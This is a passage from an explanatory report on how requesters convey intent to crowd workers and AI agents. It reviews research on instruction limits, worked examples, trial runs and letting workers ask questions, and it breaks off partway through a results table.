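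The choice of measure matters as much. Nearly all the runs passed the tests, with or without the rule, because the tests accepted both solutions. If Zhu and colleagues had only counted passed tests, as Gloaguen and colleagues did, the rule would have appeared useless. Many of the things people put in a brief also don't affect whether tests pass. A requester may care a great deal about an ID's format because another program depends on it, even though the code works either way. Gloaguen and colleagues accept this point and recommend context files for unusual conventions that an agent wouldn't otherwise follow.

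### How many instructions a model can follow

Few briefs have only one rule, and a model's chance of following every rule falls quickly as the list grows, even if it follows each one reliably. If it follows each rule 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it will follow all of 20 rules only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). To follow all 20 nine times out of ten, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

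In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested how well 15 models followed up to 12 constraints at a time, using a program to check every answer. With eight constraints, one model satisfied 41% of the constraints on average but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of its answers. If its failures had been independent, that figure would have been less than 0.1%, so the failures must have clustered in some answers. The strongest model's chance of satisfying every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below half at three or fewer.

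Models also follow each instruction less reliably as more are added. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but that with 20 instructions the rate per instruction fell to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The study attributes the decline to interference between instructions. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed the one to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and in doing so broke four others. Some of the decline may therefore come from combinations that would also be hard for a person to follow. A person would probably ask which instruction mattered more, but the model gave no warning of the conflict.

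The number of instructions at which models start to fail depends on the kind of instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring the answer to include a certain keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady at first, then dropped sharply as the number of rules grew. Keywords are easy to include and rarely conflict, so a model can handle many more keyword rules than constraints like Vasileva's.

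Instructions and the task can also interfere with each other. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions between 2 and 21% less often when they also had a problem to solve. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the answer. Emphasising the instruction and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to between 90 and 100%, but this became unreliable when there were several instructions. Instructions can also make a model worse at the task. In one case reported in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

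Most of these tests used short prompts and single answers. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. The rule, given in a context file, was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never did this without being told. Varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference. The agent followed the rule in 60% of functions with the shortest file, 64% with the longest, and slightly more with lengths in between. Moving the rule within the file or adding a contradictory instruction in a second file also made no detectable difference.

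This doesn't conflict with the studies of stacked instructions, because a long file can place few demands on any one piece of output. Most lines in a context file, for example, have nothing to do with how a function begins. This suggests that the number of rules that apply at once matters more than the length of the document.

Compliance in McMillan's sessions did depend on the task and on how far the agent had got. The agent followed the rule more than 80% of the time on small tasks with about one function, but only 45 to 73% of the time on tasks with 15 or more. On average, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function, although the pattern varied between tasks and McMillan only noticed it during the analysis. These results may also help explain why Zhu and colleagues saw nearly perfect compliance, since their agents had to apply the rule to only one small addition.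 When an agent has to follow a rule dozens of times in a row, automatically checking the finished work is safer than relying on a sentence in the brief.

These percentages will soon be out of date. Most come from models that are no longer the best available. In McMillan's study, a newer model followed the rule 82% of the time, though it also ran on a newer version of the software. Better models can handle more before the decline begins, but requesters also give them longer jobs with more requirements.

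### Which sentences to include

Wu and Quinn's warning about uptake doesn't apply to agents. An agent takes on a task whether the brief has 90 words or 9,000, so the requester loses the signal that workers used to give by declining a task. A longer brief still costs more to run, and it can lead the agent to drop some of the instructions.

An unnecessary instruction may do more harm with an agent than with a crowd worker. A worker who has done the same task fifty times skips the lines that don't matter. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues observed tended to act on what they read, so a casual line about testing thoroughly could make them run more tests on every task, even when one quick check would be enough.

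The same kind of sentence helps both crowd workers and agents, one that tells them something they could not have worked out from what they had. Workers needed to know about shortening web addresses, Claude needed to know that the tests were slow, and the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study needed to know that the new code should differ from the old. The evidence is stronger for agents than for crowd workers. The evidence for crowd workers rests mainly on one small experiment and one common mistake.

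Instructions that helped a Mechanical Turk worker can be useless to a coding agent, because the worker had little besides the task page and the agent can read the whole project. The agent's brief can leave out whatever the project files already show, as long as the requester still wants what they show. The files usually don't show who will use the result or how much the requester is able to maintain. For the participant who worried about the database, one sentence saying that he would be maintaining the system alone would probably have helped more than pages of steps for the AI to follow.

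Because of the curse of knowledge, requesters can't reliably pick out these sentences by rereading the brief. With an agent, they can delete a line, run the same task a few times and see whether anything they care about changes. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, an average run cost between 12 cents and about $1.50.

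## Showing examples of the wanted result

Some of what a requester wants is hard to put into a sentence. "Write a short, friendly summary" could mean forty words or two hundred, and people disagree about what counts as friendly. One finished summary shows the wanted length, tone, layout and amount of detail at once, including choices the requester didn't realize they were making. An example can also show a method, such as how to break a hard question into easier ones.

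Examples can help even when there is a formal specification. Developers who connect Claude to other software write a schema, which defines the inputs a tool accepts but not which inputs are normal. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, adding examples to the schema helps Claude work out when to include optional inputs and what formats to use.

An example can't show which of its features matter. Someone who reads an example summary of 43 words in two sentences can't tell whether the requester cares about the word count, the number of sentences or neither.

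### Training workers for hard searches

Wu and Quinn's experiment had too few workers to establish whether examples help, but a much larger one found that they do. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave 1,872 Mechanical Turk workers questions that usually took several web searches to answer, and required them to write down their steps.

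Everyone got the same five test questions. One group started on them immediately, and the other four first trained on two other questions. Of these four, one group solved the two questions, another solved them and then saw an expert's solution to each, the third checked two other workers' solutions, and the fourth only read the two expert solutions.

| Training | Accuracy per question | Average pay for training | Finished at least one test question | Finished all five |
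|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | $0 | 53% | 38% |
| Practice | 0.54 | $2.43 | 25% | 19% |
| Practice, then expert solutions | 0.51 | $2.44 | 26% | 19% |
| Checking other workers' solutions | 0.55 | $1.00 | 44% | 29% |
| Reading expert solutions | 0.61 | $0.20 | 52% | 39% |

Reading expert solutions gave the highest accuracy and was the cheapest form of training. Its advantage over no training was statistically significant, but its advantage over checking other workers' solutions was not. The costs do not include the time an expert needs to write the solutions.

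The accuracy figures only cover workers who stayed, which could bias the comparison. About three quarters of the workers in the two practice groups left before finishing a single test question. If people who struggle with searching were more likely to quit, the practice groups lost more of them, which would make practice look more effective than it was. The bias could also go the other way if skilled workers left because they could earn more elsewhere. The comparison between expert solutions and no training is safer because those two groups kept almost the same share of workers.

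A requester also cares about how much usable work they get. For every 100 workers who started, those who finished all five questions gave a total of about 118 correct answers after reading expert solutions, 94 without training, and just over 50 in either practice group. Practice may have made workers more accurate, but it drove so many away that the requester got fewer correct answers.

Surprisingly, workers who practised and then saw an expert solution did worse than those who saw only the expert solution. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who had just tried a question looked only for their own mistake and didn't study the expert's method. A common mistake was to stop early and submit the answer to an intermediate step. The workers who practised and then saw the solutions made this mistake least often, but they were no better at the rest of the search.

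The expert solutions seem to have taught workers what the requester expected more than how to search. Workers rated them 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task, but only 3.25 for improving their search ability in general. One worker found them helpful "in seeing how you wanted my thought process structured". The solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long. After reading them, workers wrote longer accounts of their own steps (625 characters on average, against 492 without training) and spent over a minute more on each question. Some of the gain may come from seeing how much effort the requester expected. Doroudi and colleagues didn't test whether a sentence asking for that effort would have worked as well.

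### Learning from other workers' solutions

Many requesters couldn't write an expert solution themselves, so Doroudi and colleagues looked for a substitute. They compared how well workers did after checking other people's solutions. Workers did better after checking longer solutions (a correlation of 0.46), and whether the solution had reached the right answer made no clear difference. This fits the idea that workers mainly learned from the examples how thorough to be.

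In a second experiment with 954 workers, one group checked a solution of under 800 characters and then one of at least 800. Their accuracy was 0.59, the same as that of a group that read expert solutions. Workers who checked randomly chosen solutions scored 0.57. None of these differences was significant.

The paper's claim that checking other workers' solutions can teach more than expert examples rests on 34 workers in the first of these groups, who scored 0.69. They happened to get a first solution of at least 500 characters and a second of at least 1,000. Doroudi and colleagues picked out this subgroup after the experiment, and report a significant difference only between it and the workers who got randomly chosen solutions. The evidence is weak, but the result is worth following up. The tie between the full groups is better supported and useful to requesters who have no expert, although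 checking cost $1.00 per worker, compared with 20 cents for reading.

### Examples from people who aren't experts

Requesters often have to write their own examples, and they can get them wrong. In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) paired 242 people to see how well one could describe a small computing task to another. The sender read a wordy account of the task, such as comparing apartments to find the one that lets tenants pay their rent latest, and rewrote it in simple, general terms. The receiver saw only the rewrite. Both then answered the same four test cases, two ordinary and two unusual.

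Some randomly chosen senders also saw five worked examples and had to include their own examples in the description. On average, these senders answered 0.60 more of the four cases correctly than senders without examples. Their receivers answered 0.25 more correctly, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The estimate for receivers probably understates the benefit, because it compares receivers whose senders did equally well on the test and so leaves out any gain from having a sender who understood the task better. Each extra case a sender got right went with about 0.31 more for the receiver, so the total gain may be closer to 0.43. Much of that benefit might not carry over to ordinary requesters, who already know their task.

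The senders' own examples were often poor. A third of the senders who were supposed to include examples never did. Of the 103 descriptions that had examples, only 42 had examples that were all correct.

Pickering and colleagues tested language models only as receivers, not as senders. Given the same descriptions, GPT-4 answered 60% of the cases correctly, while human receivers answered 52% correctly. The senders' examples made no significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

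In a second study, 95 people wrote descriptions directly for GPT-4 after learning the tasks from pictures, such as one of a bill with special offers. All saw examples, but only some had to write examples in their descriptions, so this study gives a cleaner measure of what examples add to a brief. Including examples made no difference when GPT-4 answered the cases itself. When it wrote a program to answer them, examples raised the number of correct answers by an average of 0.42 out of four.

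Wrong examples seemed to do harm. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 0.93 fewer cases right if all the examples in a description were wrong than if all were correct, though the people who wrote wrong examples may also have written worse descriptions. Newer models are more likely to notice when an example contradicts the instructions, but they still have to guess which one the requester meant.

### Copying surface features

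Crowd workers also copy features of an example that the requester didn't mean them to copy. The best evidence comes from datasets that test how well language models understand text. Researchers pay workers to write the questions for these datasets and want the questions to vary. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied the instructions for 14 of these datasets, which contained about eight examples on average. It identified the most common wording pattern in each set of examples, such as questions beginning "What is the name". On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples followed that pattern, and so did 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote.

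In some datasets, workers used a pattern from the instructions more often than the instructions' own examples did. Quoref tests whether a reader can tell when different words in a passage refer to the same person or thing. About 36% of the examples in its instructions followed a pattern of asking for a name, compared with about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

Some of this similarity might come from the task itself, since "how long" is an obvious way to start a question about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the Quoref task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. The group was small and included no crowd workers, but the comparison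 suggests that examples cause much of the repetition. It also suggests that the 60.5% overstates the copying, because some questions would have used the pattern anyway.

More examples didn't clearly help. In all five datasets where workers used the pattern more often than the instructions did, the instructions had a fairly large number of examples. Eight questions that begin the same way may just make the pattern easier to spot. Parmar and colleagues recommend collecting a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection.

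Copying is a problem only when the requester wants variety or when the copied feature doesn't suit the next item. A requester who wants four hundred dates in the same format wants workers to copy the format exactly.

### Examples in prompts to language models

Adding examples to a prompt, known as few-shot prompting, was for years a standard way to get better answers from language models. Anthropic's advice has become more cautious about how many to include. Its earlier guide, *Multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples and stated that "More examples = better performance". The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and recommends "a few well-crafted examples". It calls them a reliable way to control format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

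Experiments on maths problems support using examples to show format. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models of various sizes with and without worked solutions in the prompt. The stronger models did about as well or better without examples, and only weak or older models benefited from them. Examples had seemed to help the stronger models too until the researchers fixed the scoring program, which read the last number in each answer and ignored the marked box where models without examples often put theirs. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model, so it was probably not learning much from the reasoning in them.

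Examples can even make a model worse at maths. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Mathstral, a small model specialised in maths, solved 83.8% of school-level problems without examples but at most 74.2% with examples from the standard collection. It did about as well with examples it had written itself as with none. The researchers think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracted the model from the problem. Llama, a general-purpose model, improved from 67% to about 80% with the standard examples, but adding "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81% without examples.

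These results don't show that examples are useless for conveying intent, because a maths problem has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the requester wants, and a strong model can look for it without being shown how. Examples should help more when the standard is a matter of judgement, and some evidence supports this. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores for sorting texts into categories by 1 to 3%, but by almost 4% for detecting sarcasm. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tried to get models to remember and forget as people do. Showing a model five people's full responses to a memory task made its behaviour more human-like than any of the prompts without examples did. Responses from a different memory task didn't have this effect.

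An example for an agent can be a record of every step of an earlier job. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that choosing relevant records for each task worked much better than always showing the same one. Reliability was 20.8 points higher across repeated runs of a task and 23.2 points higher across variations of a task. Each extra record added about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to what the model processed. Short extracts shown at the relevant step also improved performance, with almost no extra processing.

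### When models copy too closely

An example that closely resembles the new task can mislead a model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models high-quality solutions to problems similar to those they had to solve. On a difficult maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, the example was a seating problem that allowed no two neighbours. The new problem allowed pairs and ruled out only choosing three adjacent chairs, but the model applied the stricter rule from the example.

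Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model compare the example with the new question, write down which lessons carried over, and then answer the question without seeing the example. With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 48% of the competition problems, compared with 34% when it answered directly. A requester could similarly ask an agent to list what it takes from an example before it starts, and correct the list if needed.

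Larger models seem less likely to copy a pattern blindly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on simple tasks where the answers in the examples formed an accidental pattern, such as all being the same or running 1, 2, 3, and the correct answer to the new question broke it. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) usually followed the pattern. A model with 32 billion parameters did the actual task more often, though it sometimes went back to following the pattern during training.

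Showing a model what not to do is also risky. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), very small models became more likely to repeat a failed action after seeing it, even when the text marked it as a failure. The largest model tested had about 1.2 billion parameters, so this may not apply to the models people use as agents. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably copy examples less.

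An example can also have too little influence. In Zhu and colleagues' programming tasks, an example alone was much less reliable than a written rule at getting agents to depart from the existing code. The existing code is effectively a large set of examples of the opposite choice, and adding one new example doesn't make clear which choice to follow. A requester who wants to depart from past work should therefore say so.

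### Choosing a second example

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise 300 customer emails for the support team and gives one example summary: "Kettle: lid cracked on arrival. Wants a refund." The owner wants each summary to give the product, the fault, and the customer's request if there is one, but the agent could reasonably conclude that every summary has to end with a request. When a customer writes only that a toaster burns bread on its lowest setting, the agent writes "Toaster: burns bread on the lowest setting. Wants a refund." The summary matches the example's format, but the shop may pay a refund the customer didn't request.

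The owner needs a second example email for which the two interpretations give different summaries. Another email about a broken product and a refund wouldn't help, because it would fit both. The toaster email works, and its correct summary is "Toaster: burns bread on the lowest setting. No request." With both examples in the brief, the agent can see that the last part of the summary depends on the email.

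The two examples still share features that may or may not matter. Both emails describe one fault in one product, so they don't show the agent what to do when a customer complains about a kettle and a toaster. The owner could add a third example, but a rule is shorter: "If an email mentions several products, write a line for each." The examples still show what each line should look like. To choose any of these additions, the owner has to know where the brief could go wrong, and often the easiest way to find out is to have someone try the task on a few of the emails first.

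## Trial runs before the full job

A trial run is a small sample of the work, done to let the requester correct the brief before the full job. The shop owner with 300 customer emails might give ten of them to an agent or a few crowd workers, read the summaries, and ask what was unclear. The owner then changes the brief, perhaps tests it again, and hands over the rest. Questions during the full job and comments on finished drafts can also correct a misreading, but by then the misreading may have spoiled a lot of work.

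### Trying out a brief on a few workers

Gaikwad and colleagues made trial runs compulsory for new tasks on Daemo, an experimental crowdsourcing marketplace. The requester picks a few inputs, such as restaurants to label, and three to seven workers do the task with them. A form asks the workers for comments, either in a single box or under the headings "I like", "I wish" and "What if". The requester reads the answers and comments, revises the task and then publishes it.

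To test the idea, the researchers recruited seven experienced requesters and gave them three jobs, along with the correct results. The jobs were to classify ten websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, to copy the answers to search queries from eight web pages, and to summarise a video. The researchers chose jobs they knew were easy to misread. For example, a newspaper might report neutrally on a court decision in favour of legalisation, and a worker looking for a dog's normal temperature might copy a whole paragraph instead of "102.5°F".

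The requesters wrote a brief for each job, tried it on a small group of Mechanical Turk workers and revised it. The researchers then ran the original and revised versions with randomly assigned workers. The requesters compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced each one. They preferred the revised version's result 51 times and the original's 31 times.

That is 62% of the comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats the 82 comparisons as independent when they came from only seven people. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that a significant result with so few requesters implies a large effect, which seems too strong because the original version won almost four comparisons in ten. Nobody revised a brief without first running a trial, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the brief, as it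 may have with TaskLint.

About half of the workers' feedback (49%) concerned the interface and accessibility of the page, such as links they couldn't click, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fixing the page from the benefit of conveying the intent better. Some comments identified gaps in the brief. One worker complained that the summary task "doesn't say what format you want, how long it should be". Another had to skip a web page that contained no answer, and suggested that the instructions cover that case. An agent doesn't need clickable links, so its trial would reveal fewer problems of that kind, though it might show that the agent can't open a page at all.

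### Looking for unclear cases on purpose

A small random sample often misses rare problems. If 5% of the shop's emails mention several products, ten random emails have a 40% chance of including at least one, and fifty have a 92% chance. If only 1% do, even fifty will miss the problem about 60% of the time. Fifty is a realistic size for a careful trial. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about that many texts to find missing rules before its annotators started the full job.

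Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had workers deliberately look for the problems. The job was to label pictures, starting from a bare question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" In the first stage, workers searched the web for a picture that the question didn't clearly cover, and gave it a short tag. The requester then marked some of these pictures as "yes" or "no". These rulings went into the instructions that other workers used to label the actual pictures.

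The brief for the first stage needed its own trial. Some workers sent generally ambiguous pictures, like the ones a search for "ambiguous image" brings up, so the researchers had to explain that they wanted pictures that were ambiguous for this particular question. The researchers also learned from answers that at first looked wrong. A worker who tagged a Chihuahua "toy dog" was right, because the term also means a small breed. Another worker sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

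Workers found more suitable pictures when they could see what earlier workers had submitted. Of 15 pictures collected this way, 14 fitted the request and five showed a new kind of ambiguity that was likely to matter. Of 15 pictures from people working alone, nine fitted the request and four were useful.

Pradhan and colleagues then tested the rulings on 40 pictures, using three questions with two possible meanings each. Nine workers labelled each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

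| Question, and what the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Unclear cases: pictures | Unclear cases: tags | Unclear cases: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and so on | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
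| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 89% with tags for the unclear cases. Random examples therefore added 6 points and tags added 17, which suggests that most of the gain came from choosing cases the question had left open. Tags helped most when the requester meant something unusual. Workers hardly needed help when "toy dog" meant a child's toy, but they were right less than half the time when "fake dog" meant an animal that resembles a dog.

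Tags worked better than pictures in all six tasks. A tag such as "cartoon" names the feature that matters, while workers shown only a picture have to guess it. Workers also applied rulings to similar cases. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, the instructions ruled out robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys was 22% with random examples and 100% with tags. Accuracy on wolves and foxes was lower, at 74% with tags, probably because some people can't tell a fox from a dog.

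Most requesters should expect smaller gains than these. The researchers acted as the requesters, all the tasks were about dogs, and workers had found some of the test pictures by searching for unclear cases. A normal batch of photographs would contain fewer unclear cases, so rulings on them would change fewer labels.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) relies on disagreement among workers instead of a search, treating disagreement as a sign that a category is unclear. Several workers label the same item, and when their labels differ, they explain their choices and read each other's explanations.

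When workers all fill a gap in the instructions in the same wrong way, their labels agree, so checking for disagreement won't reveal the gap. In two of Pradhan and colleagues' tasks, the ones where "dog" included wolves and where "fake dog" meant a similar animal, workers who had seen random examples labelled only about 42% of the unclear pictures correctly. The majority of nine workers was often wrong. A requester who checked only the disputed pictures would have missed many of these errors, but would have noticed the problem by looking at a few finished labels of wolves.

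### When the requester's mind changes

The requesters in both experiments knew the right answers before the trial, but the shop owner may have to decide what counts as right while reading the results. For example, the owner may not think about customers who want an apology but no refund until one of them emails.

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label items. In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a talk on this work, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37 pages.

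Random slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, the changes went one way significantly more often than the other, which suggests that they moved the boundary of the category. The second boundary wasn't necessarily better, because after four weeks some of them may have forgotten a rule they made the first time.

A requester's early decisions in a trial may contradict later ones. Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that let people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pages about cats could put all the pages about lions in one group and later move the whole group. People revised more labels with this tool than with ordinary labelling, and labelled more consistently. A requester without such a tool could list their decisions by type of case and reread the list before launching the full job.

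A newer system, *Agile Deliberation*, is for people who are still working out what they want an image classifier to recognise. It splits the category into narrower ones, then repeatedly shows the person borderline pictures to judge. The classifiers were scored on F1, which combines how many of the right pictures a classifier finds with how many of its finds are right. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher than ones based on an automatic split, and over 3% higher than ones based on people's unaided deliberation. Participants also reported a clearer idea of their own category. A 3% gain might justify 90 minutes for someone with a million pictures to sort, but probably not for someone with 300 emails.

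### Drafts, small versions and plans

A requester can sample ten emails out of 300, but a website or a research report doesn't come in separate items. Petridis and colleagues suggest two kinds of trial for such jobs, based on what their 16 professionals wanted from an AI.

One kind of trial is a rough draft. For a literature review, the agent could list the themes it intends to cover, so that the requester can check the scope, or write one finished paragraph to show the depth and tone. It could also add comments where it was unsure. The other kind is a test run, in which the agent does every step of the review with only a few papers. The requester might find that the agent can't access an important library and has used only free papers, or that it went straight to an outline without sorting the papers into themes.

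Petridis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to recognise a problem in front of them than to anticipate every possible problem. This fits the evidence that requesters overlook gaps when they reread their own briefs. But the researchers didn't build or test either kind of trial, so both remain proposals.

Requesters can also ask to approve a plan before the agent starts. One participant in the study worried that her list of instructions had "some sort of like, finality to it", so she added several points where the AI had to get her approval before continuing. A plan can reveal an unwanted method before the agent uses it. For example, the participant who feared that an AI would choose a database he couldn't maintain would see that choice in the plan and could object.

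Plans are probably less useful for spotting an unwanted result. A plan for the shop's emails might be "summarise each email in one line, giving the product, the fault and the customer's request". The owner would approve it without learning that the agent invents a refund request when the customer hasn't made one. A finished summary of the toaster email would show the mistake. No experiment here compares plans with finished samples, but a small piece of finished work seems the better trial for jobs where the form of the result matters.

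### Whether repeated runs expose a gap

When crowd workers disagree, their disagreement can reveal a gap in the instructions. Repeating an agent's run costs little, so a requester could give it the same brief ten times and look for similar disagreement among the results. This only works if the runs differ where the brief is unclear.

For programming tasks, they often don't. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the descriptions in three collections of programming problems. They had three models from 2025 write up to 25 programs for each problem, and counted two programs as the same interpretation if their outputs matched on the test inputs.

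One problem from the original collection asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind. The hidden tests required the largest whole number, so all the programs were wrong in the same way.

In the largest collection, all ten programs behaved identically for 50 to 73% of the flawed descriptions, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Sometimes the shared interpretation was the intended one, but for 23 to 55% of the flawed descriptions, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with 10 to 16% of the original descriptions. Flaws did less damage in the other two collections, where the descriptions included example inputs and outputs.

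Disagreement became more common on average when the descriptions were flawed, so a requester who sees it should take it seriously. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the brief is clear. After ten identical runs, a second interpretation could still appear in up to about a quarter of runs (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for a collection of 378 small problems. Even then, the requester would know only that the model is consistent.

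The study had no human programmers for comparison, and people might have agreed on the wrong interpretation too. Most readers would probably take "maximum value" to include decimals. When researchers remove a requirement and count every program that fails to meet it as wrong, some of those programs will follow the interpretation any sensible reader would choose. The results therefore show that repeated runs can fail to reveal a missing requirement, but not that a group of people would do better.

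Using different models helps to some extent. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a test called Orchid, which used deliberately ambiguous programming tasks. Two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for two programs from different models. Some of the extra difference may come from one model making more mistakes than another. Different models can also share a preference, as the four agents in Zhu and colleagues' study did when they had no existing code to copy.

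Asking a single model for its answer in different forms can also produce disagreement. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming problem that didn't specify how to treat an empty word. The model wrote its interpretation ten times in each of two formal languages. Eight of the ten versions in one language treated the empty word one way, and all ten in the other language treated it the other way. The researchers found this case while checking results by hand, so it shows only that the method can work.

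Models reveal ambiguity much better when they sort texts into categories. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 models and the three researchers applied the same written rules to 100 texts, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases with each other. In the half of the studies where people agreed more, two randomly drawn model labels for a text differed about 8% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. The pattern was nearly the same in the other half. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models.

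Correcting the rules helped the people and some of the models. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models' agreement with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer rules.

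The programming and classification results may differ because the tasks are ambiguous in different ways. A political speech on the border between two categories gives a reader reasons for both, so small differences between models can lead them to choose different labels. A missing detail in a programming task often has a conventional default, and models trained on similar code will tend to choose it. If so, comparing models should help the shop owner decide which complaints count as urgent, but do little to reveal that the owner wants dates in an unusual format. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

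Even for classification, a requester needs more than a couple of models. When two of 13 models disagree with the rest, about 25% of labels differ between models. Three models picked at random from those 13 would all agree 58% of the time. Models may also disagree less than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items in a safety dataset, and cites earlier work in which human annotators disagreed more than models on such tasks.

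Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a small random sample by hand and correct the labeling rules. Several models then label more texts, and people review the ones on which the models disagree. Starting by hand makes sense because the requester can catch mistakes that all the models share. Running a single model repeatedly can also help identify unclear texts, but Nakamura and colleagues found that the usefulness of this method varied.

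Requesters may get more variety by asking for it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, rebuilt three crowdsourcing systems with language models in place of workers. They found that a model's randomness was a poor substitute for the differences between people, and that the prompts had to ask for varied answers explicitly. The models they used are now old, but the advice is easy to follow. The shop owner could ask the agent to find which of the 300 emails the brief doesn't clearly cover, and to write two different summaries of each that both fit it, instead of running the same brief ten times. The owner can then choose between the summaries and add the choice to the brief, much as Pradhan and colleagues did with the pictures of dogs.

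## Letting workers ask: the crowd experiments

Even after a careful trial run, workers will find some gaps in the brief only during the full job. A worker who finds one can guess, give up the task or ask the requester. Waiting for a reply took too long to be worthwhile on most microtasks, so Manam and Quinn built WingIt to make it easier for workers to ask questions and for requesters to answer them. Their experiment directly measures how much a reply improves the work.

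### Questions with a proposed answer

Manam and Quinn think requesters should be free to write hasty instructions, with workers filling in the gaps for extra pay. In WingIt, a worker who finds a gap either posts a question or edits the instructions directly. Either way, the worker must include a best guess at what the requester wants. The requester gets an email and can approve the guess with one click or correct it. The answer then becomes part of the instructions for everyone who does the task later.

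A proposed answer saves the requester some typing and shows how the worker has understood the task. If a worker asks "Which film?" and adds "I think the most recent one", the requester learns not only that something is missing but also what will happen if nobody replies. The woman in Clark and Brennan's example did something similar when she repeated the man's words so that he could confirm them.

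The experiment had five versions. In two, workers asked a question or made an edit and then waited for the requester's reply, which they were promised within three minutes. In another two, they asked or edited but continued immediately, acting on their own guess. Later workers saw that guess as part of the instructions unless the requester came back and disagreed. WingIt was designed to discard any work done before such a disagreement. The fifth version gave workers no way to ask.

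Manam and Quinn randomly assigned 304 workers to these versions and used the 34 lookup tasks with 65 planted ambiguities described earlier. Workers earned 40 cents per task and a bonus for each guess: 10 cents if it matched the requester's intent, 5 cents if it was relevant but didn't match, and nothing if it was irrelevant.

| Version | Correct answers | Ambiguities guessed, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
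| Edit, then wait for the requester | 64% | 24 |
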